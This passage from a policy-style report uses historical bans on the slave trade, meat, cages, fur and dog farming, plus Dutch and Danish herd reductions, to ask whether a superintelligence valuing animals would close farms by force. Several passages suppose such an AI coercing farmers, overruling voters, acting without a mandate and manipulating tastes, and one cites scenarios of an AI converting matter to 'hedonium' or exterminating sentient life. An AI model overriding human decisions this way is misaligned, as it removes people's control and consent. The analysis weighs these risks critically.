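Buying out farmers would probably be cheaper. The earlier estimate for giving every American who works in animal agriculture three years' pay was under 1 per cent of one year's national income, though that leaves out the value of barns and herds. The closest parallel to apprenticeship is a long phase-out, during which animals would continue to suffer. Like the apprentices, they would need someone to check that the owners kept to the agreement.

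### How much of the credit force deserves

Historians disagree about whether the Royal Navy ended the trade. David Eltis concluded that its patrols did very little before 1850, and that they worked afterwards only because Brazil and then Cuba withdrew from the trade. Gwee and Tan find the patrols modestly effective at best. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80 per cent of the trade's elimination, but they attribute the Brazilian and Cuban bans to British pressure.

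Much of the dispute is therefore about Brazil. Chasing ships at sea freed thousands of people but left the demand for slaves intact. Coercing the government of Brazil, the biggest buyer, worked far better. Some historians say Brazil also had its own reasons to act, including planters' debts to slave traders and fear of revolts. But traders were exporting more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa in the late 1840s, most of them to Brazil. If British pressure ended that traffic even three years early, it probably spared more people than the British squadron freed in half a century.

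Martinez argues that the campaign needed both force and law. Treaties gave the navy the right to search ships, the courts gave its captures some legitimacy, and warships made reluctant governments return to the treaties.

It is harder to say whether the force was necessary, as defending a third party requires. Britain had spent decades on treaties before it attacked Brazil's ports, which counts in its favour. But in 1846 Parliament voted to end the extra duties on slave-grown sugar, and sugar production and the demand for slaves then rose steeply in Brazil and Cuba. By 1850 the navy was burning Brazilian slave ships while British shoppers bought Brazilian sugar. Keeping the duties would have been gentler and might have reduced the force Britain needed. A country that closed its own chicken farms but kept importing chicken would make the same mistake.

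The attempt to suppress the trade also had victims. Britain sent an abolitionist consul to Cuba in 1840 to press for the freedom of illegally imported slaves. After a revolt there in 1844, the colonial authorities cracked down brutally on free black people.

### What happened to the people freed

The navy didn't return the people it rescued to their homes. Many died on the voyage to a court or while they waited in harbour for a verdict. According to Lester, before 1834 British officials forced at least 8,000 of them into the army or navy and bound others to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. Britain later shipped about 15,000 from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where planters were short of labour. In Cuba and Brazil, many of the people the courts freed were in practice enslaved again.

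Martinez is more positive about Sierra Leone, where in her view the 65,000 people freed by the mixed courts were truly free, as long as they stayed in British territory and traders didn't recapture them. Traders did recapture some of them. Richards, in *The Adjudication of Slave Ship Captures, Coercive Intervention, and Value Exchange* (2020), describes three men who swore before a Freetown magistrate in 1844 that traders had sold them into the Atlantic trade a second time.

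Even sincere rescuers may treat the people they save as labour or as a nuisance. An AI that seized 23 billion animals would have to decide what to do with them, and most modern meat chickens are too unhealthy to live long anywhere. Many would probably die within days of being rescued.

### Anti-slavery as a reason for conquest

Stopping the trade also gave Britain a reason to take territory. According to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, the navy captured Lagos in 1851 because it was one of the last slaving ports on the coast. Britain annexed it ten years later. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, the fight against the slave trade produced a new idea of armed intervention, which became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action. King Leopold II of Belgium, for instance, presented his colony in the Congo as a campaign against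 slave traders, but his agents then forced Congolese people to gather rubber.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that nobody in 1807 could have foreseen the scramble for Africa, so conquest doesn't explain why the campaign began. That makes the campaign a better warning, because power created for sincere motives can still pass to people with worse ones. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the case that liberals should use force sparingly and think harder about alternatives. Some abolitionists thought so at the time, and Quakers who opposed all military force were among those who wanted to withdraw the squadron in the late 1840s.

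### How far animal farming is comparable

Enslaved people could fight back and say what they wanted. They won their own freedom in Haiti, and the planters' savage response to an 1831 revolt in Jamaica helped turn British opinion against slavery. They could also give evidence, as the three men in Freetown did. A hen can struggle and cry out, but she can't tell a court whether she prefers a barn to a cage, or tell her rescuers that they have misjudged her needs. An enforcer acting for hens would therefore have to rely on estimates like those earlier in this report, and would get much less correction when it was wrong.

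The opponents of the trade also had votes at home. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, but they did little about it until the 1780s, a gap that still puzzles historians (discussed in Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*). The campaign turned that belief into action, and in 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation. Many people today similarly dislike factory farming but keep buying its products, and no bloc of voters opposed to it could decide a national election. If Kaufmann and Pape are right, animal advocates wouldn't need a majority, but they would need to be numerous, stubborn and useful to more than one party.

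The campaign rested on political support at home, so Parliament could have stopped it, and in 1850 it debated withdrawing the squadron. A superintelligence acting alone would have no voters behind it, and nobody could recall it. It would lack a mandate everywhere, as Britain did when it acted against Brazil. An AI could make itself more accountable by accepting something like the mixed courts, with human judges who could order it to give a farm back.

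Britain also gave up much less than the world would by ending livestock farming. Sugar became more expensive, but few people in Britain relied on it to keep their children healthy, whereas some herding families rely on milk for that. The comparison works best for factory farms in rich countries, where people could replace the food.

Some people reject the comparison between slavery and animal agriculture. Slaveholders defended themselves by likening Africans to livestock, and the comparison can repeat that insult. In 2005 PETA toured an exhibition that set pictures of slavery and lynching beside pictures of slaughterhouses, and officials of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, condemned it. Other critics think the wrongs differ in kind, because slavery denied people their liberty, their families and their standing as equals, which a hen never had.

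Defenders of the comparison can answer that it concerns the enforcers and the profits, not the victims. Someone who thinks a slave's claim is thousands of times stronger than a hen's can still learn from what the patrols did and didn't achieve. That seems right for the practical lessons, but the moral verdict doesn't carry over as easily. Most people approve of the navy boarding slave ships because the captives were human beings with a right to be free, so a case for raiding chicken farms has to rest on what chickens suffer instead.

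## Bans on slaughter and farming practices, and how they were enforced

Britain's navy enforced a moral rule mainly against foreigners, but governments have also forbidden their own people to kill certain animals or farm them in certain ways, sometimes for the animals' sake and sometimes for religious reasons. These laws differed in what they banned, how officials enforced them, whether people obeyed and who bore the cost.

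### Japan's bans on meat and cruelty

In 675 Emperor Tenmu forbade the Japanese to eat cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens. The edict applied only from spring to early autumn, and it left out deer and wild boar, probably the meats people ate most. Buddhist teaching was one motive, and the ban also protected plough animals during the farming season. People of all classes went on eating meat and often called it medicine, according to the University of Pittsburgh. In the early eighteenth century a shop in Edo, now Tokyo, specialised in boar, deer, bear and dog. Still, most Japanese ate little meat until the late nineteenth century, so a weakly enforced ban that fitted people's religion may have shaped their habits over time.

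The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled from 1680 to 1709, tried much harder to enforce his bans. His Laws of Compassion made mistreating a dog punishable by death, as Beatrice Bodart-Bailey describes in *The Dog Shogun*. grape Japan reports that he ordered ten men of samurai rank to kill themselves for shooting birds and selling them. According to the Japan Medical Association, officials offered informers 30 ryo, roughly $30,000 in today's money, for reporting a dog-killer.

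Under the laws, officials also punished owners whose dogs were injured, so many people abandoned their dogs. The government then had to build huge kennels on the edge of the city. Tokyo Weekender (2017) puts the number of dogs in them at over 50,000, and other accounts put it at 100,000 or more. Edo's taxpayers paid about $170 million in today's money to build the kennels and feed the dogs for a year.

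Tsunayoshi's edicts were widely unpopular but caused no rebellion, according to EBSCO's *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi*. His successor scrapped most of them soon after Tsunayoshi died. A superintelligence wouldn't have to die, so it could keep an unpopular law in force much longer than a shogun.

### Maharashtra's beef ban

Most Indian states ban the slaughter of cows, which are sacred to Hindus. Maharashtra has banned it since 1976. In 1995 its legislators voted to protect bulls and bullocks (castrated males that pull ploughs) as well, but the Indian president didn't approve the change until March 2015. It took effect almost at once. *A Ban on Beef* (Chung, 2015) reports that the law also forbade possessing beef from other states, and that offenders faced a fine of 10,000 rupees and five years in prison. Buffalo meat, about a quarter of the beef market, stayed legal.

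Police and groups that supported the ban both enforced it. A dealers' leader told BOOM, an Indian news site, that both were harassing traders and seizing their animals even though the Bombay High Court had given the trade temporary relief. In 2016 the court upheld the ban on slaughter but struck down the ban on possessing beef from other states.

The legal trade stopped quickly. Slaughterhouses that had been killing almost 300,000 cattle a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indian state's ban on cattle slaughter is driving farmers to ruin* (2015), now stood idle. Much of the cost fell on Hindu farmers, who had relied on selling old animals to butchers. One farmer walked a bull more than 10 miles to market and couldn't sell it for even half of the 35,000 rupees it would once have fetched. Another told the People's Archive of Rural India that water and fodder for each old animal cost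 1,000 rupees a week. At that rate, keeping an animal for eight months would cost about as much as the bull had once been worth. The state's chief minister had promised shelters for such animals, but they hadn't appeared.

The trade employed mostly Muslims, and Dalits (the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy) did much of the leather work. Maharashtra had about 150,000 cattle merchants. Scroll.in reported that a butcher who owed farmers 200,000 rupees for cattle he could no longer slaughter killed himself six months after the ban.

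Human Rights Watch counted at least 44 people killed by cow-protection groups across India between May 2015 and December 2018, 36 of them Muslims. Most of the killings happened outside Maharashtra, so its law can't explain them. If traders can be killed for driving cattle to market, they stop buying, and farmers are left with animals they can't sell. Murugesan and Singh compared regions and periods with more and less violence, and found that the violence cut households' cattle holdings by more than 10 per cent. Road accidents involving stray cattle rose by 200 per cent, and farmers reported that strays were destroying their crops.

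The bans may also have harmed people's health. *The nutritional cost of beef bans in India* (Dasgupta, Majid and Orman, 2023) compares women from groups that traditionally eat beef with women from groups that don't, as states introduced bans at different times. It estimates that the bans lowered haemoglobin in the first group by 1.2 grams per litre, about 1 per cent of a healthy level. The average loss is small, but it affects many women who were already anaemic.

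The law probably did not help cattle either. An old bullock that a butcher would have killed might instead starve on a roadside. The Wire's *The Beef Ban Effect* describes farmers replacing cattle with buffalo, which they can still sell for slaughter.

### Cages and fur in Europe

In 1999 the European Union banned battery cages without a nest, perch or litter, with effect from 1 January 2012. Farmers could still use larger "enriched" cages with at least 750 square centimetres per hen. Despite more than twelve years' notice, 13 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. The European Commission opened proceedings against all 13, and most of them then complied. The Commission took Italy and Greece to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against both in 2014 without fining them. The court normally fines a country only if the country ignores a first ruling.

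Farmers paid for the new housing, and so did shoppers, since egg prices jumped in spring 2012. The law didn't apply to imported eggs or egg powder, so a biscuit factory could still buy from battery farms abroad.

Fur farms have been easier to close. England and Wales banned them in 2000, gave farmers until 2003 and compensated them, but only about a dozen mink farms were left by then. The Netherlands had a much larger industry, and in 2012 its parliament voted to end mink farming by 2024. Farmers sued, and a court in The Hague agreed in 2014 that the law gave them too little compensation for their property, but higher courts reversed that decision. After Covid-19 spread through the mink farms in 2020, the government closed the remaining farms early and paid the farmers. Poland, the largest fur producer in the EU, passed a law in late 2025 that gives its farms until the end of 2033 and pays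 more to those that close sooner.

Fur is a luxury, and few voters farm it or wear it. Britain banned fur farming but still allows shops to sell imported fur, so the ban moved some of the harm abroad.

### California's pork rules

California's Proposition 12, which 63 per cent of voters approved in 2018, requires at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres) for each breeding pig and cage-free housing for hens. It also bars shops from selling eggs, veal or uncooked cuts of pork from animals kept in tighter conditions, wherever the farm is. Inspectors certify suppliers, and a seller who breaks the rules risks a $1,000 fine or 180 days in jail.

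Almost all the pig farms that supply California are in other states, and the pork industry argued that California had no right to regulate them. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the industry's challenge to Proposition 12 by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution doesn't address what kind of pork chops shops may sell. Full enforcement for pork began in January 2024, more than five years after Californians voted for the law.

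Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, used supermarket scanner data to compare California with states without such rules. Relative to those states, California's pork prices rose by 73 cents a pound and stayed up for the two years studied. Loin prices rose most. The price of sausage, which the law exempts, didn't rise, so the law probably caused the increase. California's share of American pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 per cent.

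Shoppers in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, spent about $403 million extra over roughly two years, or under $9 per resident. Farmers who had changed their barns received only 30 per cent of that. More than half was added between the packing plant and the checkout, so shops may have gained more from the law than farmers did.

The fall in pork sales may not have been good for animals overall. Twenty kilograms of pork is about a fifth of a pig, or about 40 days of a pig's life. By the earlier method, replacing that pork with chicken would multiply the weighted days of animal life by nearly nine, though some shoppers will have bought beef or beans instead.

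In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would override the law by stopping states from applying such rules to pork from elsewhere. The Senate's version left the act out. *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the compromise committee leaders published on 6 December also omits it. Congress has yet to pass the bill.

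Some pork producers now depend on the law. A Missouri farmer who gets about 5 per cent more for the pigs he sells in California told Moynihan (2026), in *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*, that he could lose that market if the law were overridden. Even Tyson and Seaboard, which wanted the law overturned, now supply California, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from the Center for Humane Economy, a campaign group. Farmers who have already paid for bigger pens have good reason to want their competitors to pay for them too.

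### South Korea's dog-meat law

In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted unanimously to end the farming of dogs for meat. The trade was already shrinking. In a 2022 Gallup Korea poll, 8 per cent of adults had eaten dog in the past year, down from 27 per cent in 2015.

South Korea bans breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for food from 7 February 2027. 報新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the maximum penalties as three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for slaughter, and two years or 20 million won for farming or selling. It reports no penalty for eating dog. Farms that closed in the first six months received 600,000 won per dog, and the payment falls in stages to 225,000 won for farms that close later.

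Inspections of dog meat farms began before the ban. Officials can shut a farm at once if it adds dogs or fails to keep males and females apart, and they search every month for unregistered farms. Ko (2026) reports in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* that only 198 of 1,537 farms were still open by 21 September 2026. The number of dogs on farms had fallen from 468,000 to about 7,600.

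Most of those dogs did not survive. Of about 394,000 dogs on the farms that had closed, owners sold roughly 97 per cent for slaughter or into the trade, and people adopted 623. The payment rules encouraged this, because farmers got their money only after officials confirmed that the site was empty and the cages were gone. Dogs are private property, and the government had no power to seize them or make owners sell. Traders would probably have slaughtered these dogs anyway, so the main gain from the ban is that farmers won't breed more. But an AI that wanted to save the animals alive on the day of a ban would have to pay for their care, or farmers would probably send them to slaughter early.

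Restaurants have done worse than farms. Oral (2026), in *Güney Kore'de 5 bin 600 işletme için son yaz*, reports that more than 5,600 businesses are affected. Teo (2026), in *South Korea's dog meat restaurants face their final 'dog days'*, interviewed a woman who has run a stew shop in Seoul for 45 years and says her business has fallen to a third of what it was. Some owners have switched to black goat, with limited success, which also increases the number of goats slaughtered.

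### Bans that voters refused

In September 2022 the Swiss voted on an initiative to end factory farming. It would have given farms up to 25 years to reach organic standards for animal welfare, and applied the same standards to imports. About 63 per cent voted no, and only one canton, the city of Basel, voted yes. Yet Switzerland had shown concern for farm animals before, phasing out battery cages by the end of 1991, two decades before the EU.

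In November 2024, Denver's voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses by about 64 to 36 per cent. The city had only one slaughterhouse, a lamb plant partly owned by its roughly 160 workers, and opponents talked mostly about the workers' jobs. In Sonoma County, a farming area north of San Francisco, 85 per cent also voted against a measure that would have closed large animal farms within three years. Nearby Berkeley approved a similar ban on the same day, but it had no factory farms.

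Opinion polls had suggested much more support. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 49 per cent of American adults favoured a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses. People give up nothing by answering a poll, and no one is campaigning against the ban when they answer, which probably explains much of the gap. A superintelligence that took such polls as consent would be making a serious mistake.

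### What separates the laws that held

| Law | Notice | Payment to producers | Covers goods from elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra's beef ban | Almost none | None | Yes, until a court ruling in 2016 | Legal slaughter stopped, farmers abandoned cattle |
| EU cage ban | 12 years | No general scheme | No | 13 states late, then mostly obeyed |
| English and Welsh fur ban | 2 years | Yes | No | All farms closed |
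| Proposition 12 | 5 years | None, but higher prices | Yes | Held, with dearer pork |
| South Korea's dog-meat ban | 3 years | Yes | Yes | 87 per cent of farms closed before the ban |

Advance notice helps most when producers have an alternative. An egg farmer could buy different housing and a Korean dog farmer could take compensation, but an Indian farmer with an old bullock had nowhere to send it. Long notice can also tempt producers to wait. Some European egg producers probably delayed because they hoped the EU would postpone the deadline.

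Majority support isn't enough to keep a ban peaceful. India's beef laws are popular with many Hindus, and in a 2021 Pew survey 72 per cent of Hindus said that a person who eats beef cannot be a Hindu. But private groups there decided for themselves who was guilty and attacked them. The dog-meat ban also falls on a minority, but it involves no religious conflict, it doesn't punish diners, and inspectors enforce it. An AI that publicly condemned farmers might provoke attacks like those in India even if its own methods were gentle, so it would have to protect the farmers as well as the animals.

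A ban on production that doesn't cover imports can move the suffering abroad, much as Britain abolished slavery in its colonies but later imported slave-grown sugar from Brazil. California's Proposition 12 avoids this by regulating sales, but this also burdens farmers in other states, who had no vote on it, which is why the dispute reached the Supreme Court and Congress.

These cases can't show how much notice and payment achieve alone, because governments mostly ban things that few people do. South Korea's farms held 468,000 dogs, and the world's factory farms hold about 50,000 times as many animals. No electorate has yet agreed to give up a meat that most of its voters eat every week, even with 25 years' notice. That supports premise 6, that nothing less than force would end animal farming, at least for now. An AI that closed farms in Switzerland or Sonoma would be overruling people who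 had recently been asked and had refused.

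## State-led livestock reductions in the Netherlands and Denmark

The Netherlands and Denmark have recently tried to shrink their herds, which matter far more to their economies than dogs did to South Korea's. They acted to protect nature, the climate and public health, and hardly at all for the animals' sake. Both faced farmers who didn't want to stop, and dealt with them in very different ways.

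### The Dutch nitrogen crisis

Manure gives off ammonia, which drifts onto heaths and bogs. The nitrogen in the ammonia acts as fertiliser, so grasses and brambles crowd out the rarer plants that EU law requires the Netherlands to protect. Dutch officials used to approve new barns and roads on the promise that later measures would cut nitrogen. In May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that this breached EU law. The ruling stalled farm permits and thousands of building projects.

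In October 2019 farmers drove more than 2,000 tractors to The Hague, after an MP from a governing party had proposed halving the number of livestock. In June 2022 ministers published a map of the nitrogen emission cuts they wanted in each area, and the government estimated that about 11,200 farms would have to close. Farmers blocked motorways and supermarket depots and turned up at the home of the nitrogen minister, Christianne van der Wal. Police shot at a tractor driven by a 16-year-old, who was unhurt. In November Van der Wal promised the biggest polluters a generous buyout and said compulsory purchase would follow if too few accepted.

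In March 2023, voters responded to the nitrogen plans by putting BBB, a farmers' party founded in 2019, first in all twelve provinces, which were supposed to carry out those plans. BBB joined the national government in 2024 and took the agriculture ministry. The new cabinet dropped compulsory purchase and cancelled most of a fund of about €24 billion. In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ordered the state to meet its legal target for 2030 or pay €10 million. The cabinet fell that June, and BBB went from seven seats to four in the October election.

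### What the buyouts paid and who took them

The voluntary buyout opened in July 2023 as two main schemes. The ordinary one pays farmers for the full lost value of their barns and for their production rights, which are tradable permits that cap how many animals a farm may hold. The other is for the farms that deposit the most nitrogen on nature areas, and it pays 120 per cent of the barns' lost value, plus demolition costs. Farmers who accept a buyout may never again keep the same kind of animal anywhere in the EU.

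*Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen* (Van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,576 applications and 1,045 grants by October 2025, with €2.37 billion committed, or about €2.4 million for each site still taking part. RVO, the agency that runs the schemes, reports 960 live grants in January 2026 in its *Rapportage potentiële opbrengsten LBV-regelingen* (2026). Those grants and a smaller scheme for goats, rabbits and calves cover about 61,000 dairy cows, 1.5 million pigs and 6.4 million poultry, including roughly an eighth of the country's pigs and about 4 per cent of its dairy cows. Only 51 farms had completed every step, including demolition, though several hundred more had got rid of their animals.

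More than half of the farmers who joined were over 55, and many had no successor, so the money paid for an early retirement. Dairy farmers were less willing to join than pig farmers, which advisers who guided farmers through the schemes attributed to a stronger attachment to their land and animals. Other farmers withdrew because they couldn't get permission to start another business on the site, or because milk, meat and egg prices had risen. Since 2025 the state has also cancelled 30 per cent of a dairy farmer's rights when they are sold outside the family. This raised the price of the remaining rights, which the state was itself trying to buy, and made selling the farm to another farmer more attractive.

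The schemes were legally voluntary, but not everyone felt they had a choice. Officials had called the largest emitters "peak polluters", and some farmers took the label as an accusation. One calf farmer told an adviser that you hardly dare say any more that you keep calves. Banks sometimes refused loans to farms whose future looked doubtful.

### Where Dutch policy stands

In June 2026 the present Dutch minority cabinet published a new plan in the agriculture ministry's letter to parliament, *Weer ruimte voor boer, natuur en bouw* (Ministerie van LVVN, 2026). The cabinet aims to cut farms' ammonia emissions by 42 to 46 per cent between 2019 and 2035, and has reserved €20 billion, including €2.75 billion for voluntary closures. Pascoe (2026), in *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*, reports that emissions have fallen by 18 per cent since 2019 and that the government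 says it will not force anyone to sell. If the other measures fail, though, ministers would cut every livestock farmer's production rights in 2035.

The Dutch government's environmental assessment agency expects the measures to fall narrowly short of the target. Boezeman, Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *Reflectie op ‘Weer ruimte voor boer, natuur en bouw’*, estimate that the measures worked out so far would cut emissions by about 40 per cent, and that closing the gap would require cutting farmers' rights by a further 5 to 10 per cent. They also think the threat of that cut could discourage the investments the plan depends on, because a farmer could spend heavily on a cleaner barn, meet the standard for that farm and still have to give up animals if the country missed its target.

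The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, called the blanket cut "a no-go for the cabinet" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Farmers face livestock cuts as nitrogen plan falls short*). A motion by BBB leader Van der Plas (2026) asks the government not to use such cuts. Van Essen also rejected a weaker plan from farmers' groups, with zones of 250 metres around nature areas instead of 500 or 1,000, because he expects it would end up in court (Darroch, 2026, *Van Essen dismisses farmers’ alternative nitrogen emissions plan*).

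In November the cabinet presented its nitrogen law. Provinces have until September 2028 to draw the zones (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding*). Inside them, the limit will eventually fall to 1.5 cows per hectare. The law still needs opposition votes. Even if it passes, the state will miss the old law's targets, which require nitrogen levels to be below the damaging threshold on half of the sensitive land by 2030 and on 74 per cent by 2035. Boezeman and colleagues expect 43 per cent in 2035.

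The policy has survived partly because it affects people other than farmers. Builders can't get permits while nitrogen levels stay high, and NL Times' *Dutch farmers denounce sweeping nitrogen emissions cuts* (2026) reports that business groups and environmentalists welcomed the June plan. Britain's antislavery campaigners also did best when their cause was useful to others. But the courts probably mattered more, because they kept the targets in place while a farmers' party ran the ministry. They could do so because EU law protects heathland, but no comparable law requires the Dutch state to reduce the number of hens.

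### Denmark's mink

Denmark moved much faster than the Netherlands. On 4 November 2020 the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill every mink in the country. The coronavirus had spread through mink farms and back into people, with mutations that scientists feared would make vaccines less effective. Health officials had found the most worrying variant in 12 people. Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink skins, with about 1,100 farms. Farmers, police and soldiers killed 15 to 17 million animals, most of them within weeks.

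Denmark's government had the power to order mink culls only on infected farms and those near them. Within a week of the order, ministers admitted that they'd had no legal basis for culling mink on other farms. By then police had phoned farmers with a script that left little room to refuse, and officials had offered a bonus of 20 kroner per mink for culling quickly. The agriculture minister resigned. In December, after farmers who might have objected had already lost their mink, parliament banned mink farming until the end of 2021. It later extended the ban by a year.

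The haste also caused practical failures. Workers buried millions of mink in shallow trenches in Jutland, and gas from the rotting bodies pushed some back to the surface. The state later dug up the mink and burned them.

In June 2022, a commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's statements had been grossly misleading, but it did not find that she had known the order was unlawful. Some officials did know, and a paper prepared for ministers had mentioned the problem. Parliament reprimanded her, and a small party that had supported her government forced an early election. Her Social Democrats then won their best result in two decades. The party probably survived the illegal order at the polls because the order fell on a small industry, the state paid for it and most voters were frightened of the virus.

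The Danish parliament initially set aside up to about 19 billion kroner (€2.5 billion) in compensation, or a little over €2 million per farm. That is close to what the Dutch paid volunteers, so compulsion was faster but didn't save much money.

Denmark's 2020 order to cull its mink helped the animals less than one might expect from the number killed. Farmers kill most of their mink for fur every November, so the majority had only weeks to live anyway. The larger benefit was that hardly anyone restarted when mink farming became legal again in 2023, since most farmers had accepted compensation for closing and fur prices were low.

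### A tax that farmers helped to write

In June 2024 the Danish government agreed to tax livestock emissions after months of talks with the main farmers' organisation, the country's largest conservation group, trade unions, industry and local councils. IceNews described the tax as the first of its kind in Europe (*Europe's first carbon tax on agriculture to be introduced by Denmark*, 2024). A majority in parliament backed the deal that November.

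Agrárszektor's *Nincs mese* (2024) gives the rates of Denmark's livestock emissions tax as 300 kroner (about €40) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent from 2030, rising to 750 kroner in 2035. Farmers can deduct 60 per cent of the average emissions for each type of animal, so a typical farmer effectively pays 120 kroner a tonne at first and 300 later. Because the deduction is based on the average, a farmer who cuts emissions below it still saves the full rate on each tonne cut. The tax on a dairy cow that emits 5.6 tonnes a year would be 672 kroner in 2030 and 1,680 in 2035. Spread over 10,000 litres of milk, the 2035 tax is only about 2 euro cents a litre.

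The new Danish coalition formed in June 2026 kept the tax and agreed to ban the expansion of pig farms, according to Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026). It has also continued to pay farmers to accept environmental rules. That month it set aside 1.23 billion kroner to offset losses from new limits on nitrogen pollution, according to B.T.'s *Landbruget får milliardstor kompensation i ny kvælstofaftale* (2026).

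A separate tax on farming carbon-rich lowland soils, due in 2028, shows how such deals are weakened. An agreement in December 2026 lets farmers keep cultivating this land without paying, but they owe the tax retroactively if they later refuse a specific project to restore it. *Ny aftale om lavbundsjorder* (Malat, 2026) describes a farmer who has waited nine years for a wetland project and would now rather pay the tax than risk the back payments.

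Reaching agreement required a modest policy. The deal aimed to cut farming emissions by at least 2.2 million tonnes in 2030, but the government's independent Climate Council warned in November 2026 that about 1.4 million tonnes of those cuts might not be achieved. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports that the council's deputy chair doubted the target was possible with today's livestock production. The council suggested fewer animals, new production methods or different kinds of animal. The last option could be bad for animals if chickens replaced cows.

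### Speed, consent and staying power

| | Dutch buyouts | Danish mink order | Danish livestock tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Opened four years after the ruling, still unfinished | Most animals dead within weeks | Six years from agreement to first payment |
| Legality | Lawful, and driven by court rulings | No legal basis for healthy farms outside the zones | Agreed with a majority in parliament |
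| Payment | About €2.4 million a site | Over €2 million a farm | 60 per cent deduction, plus subsidies |
| Consent | Voluntary, under threat of worse | None | Farmers' leaders signed |
| Durability | Closures bind for good, but national policy has reversed twice | Industry almost gone, even without a ban | Has survived one change of government, untested until 2030 |

The Danish mink order was the fastest and least lawful of the three measures, and it ended the industry, which shows that illegitimate force can succeed. But mink fur was a luxury that Danes mostly exported. The Dutch government threatened compulsion against the farmers who produce the country's milk and pork, and the threat helped to elect a party that withdrew it.

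### What buying everyone out would cost

The Dutch schemes, including the smaller one, cost about €300 per animal. At that rate, buying out the 23 billion animals on the world's factory farms would cost €6.9 trillion, or about 7 per cent of a year's world income. Britain paid its slave owners a smaller share, 5 per cent of national income. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of those animals are chickens, which are much cheaper to buy out than cows, and barns cost less in poorer countries.

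Even the full price looks cheap if chickens count at the median weight. It comes to about €18,000 per unit of suffering, counting only the suffering prevented in the first year. Dutch health authorities will consider treatments that cost up to €80,000 per year of healthy life. A year of healthy life is 0.2 units on the earlier scale, so that limit works out to €400,000 a unit.

But one country's buyout may prevent much less suffering than that. Some Dutch farmers have seen fittings from closed barns sold to other European countries, and concluded that Europe's herd isn't shrinking. If people eat as much pork as before, pigs in Spain or Poland can replace those no longer raised in Brabant. An agent that could act everywhere would avoid this, though it would have to deal with farmers in every country at once.

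### What a more capable agent could fix

Much of the delay in the Dutch reductions came from a lack of information. The state based its payments for barns on the year they were built because valuing each one would have taken too long, and this put off farmers who had renovated old barns. The farm-by-farm emission limits planned for 2035 need a measuring system that isn't yet working. A superintelligence could presumably value every barn in a day and offer each farmer the lowest price they would accept. It could also find them a new business and a permit for it, and avoid mistakes like Denmark's failure to bury its culled mink deep enough.

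Money would also be less of a constraint if the AI made the world much richer, but it isn't the only obstacle to buying out farms. Many Dutch farmers turned down millions because they wanted to keep farming or have someone else take over the farm. A better offer would persuade some of them, but others would find money a poor substitute for the farm.

Better information doesn't necessarily produce trust. Some Dutch farmers don't believe that nitrogen is a problem, and they distrust the official model that calculates how much of their ammonia lands on a heath kilometres away. They would prefer limits based on emissions from their own barns. A superintelligence's estimate of how much a hen suffers would be even harder for farmers to check than the nitrogen model.

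The Danish government had legal advice but went ahead without acting on it. An AI would know the law, but that would make no difference if it had already decided that the animals couldn't wait. Denmark at least had an inquiry that could question the prime minister under oath and a parliament that could reprimand her.

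## Whether a superintelligence that counted animals would use force

Denmark's ministers ordered an unlawful cull because they feared a virus, whereas an AI that closed farms by force would do so because of how its makers designed it to make decisions. People have proposed several sets of goals for a superintelligence, which would lead it to treat farmers in very different ways.

### Maximising welfare, or doing what is right

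An AI that maximised total welfare would take whichever available action left the most pleasure minus suffering. Coercing people, lying to them or secretly changing their tastes would count against an action only as far as it made people feel worse. On the calculations so far, such an AI would close the factory farms and probably keep the good pasture farms. It would pay farmers only if the money did more good with them than elsewhere.

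It might go beyond ending animal farming, to outcomes that few people who campaign for hens would want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that converts the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Existing brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so all people would probably die, and presumably hens would too. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström, describes an even bleaker case. If every sentient creature suffers more than it enjoys, the best possible total of pleasure minus suffering is zero, and an AI maximising that total would exterminate everything that feels.

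Bostrom also considers telling a superintelligence to do whatever is objectively morally right, and leaving it to find out what that is. Its treatment of farms would then depend on which moral theory is true. If Francione's is true, the AI would want to end all use of animals but wouldn't use violence to do it. If only pleasure and suffering matter, it would behave like the maximiser. Häggström suspects that there are no moral truths. If he is right, the AI could follow an instruction to shut itself down.

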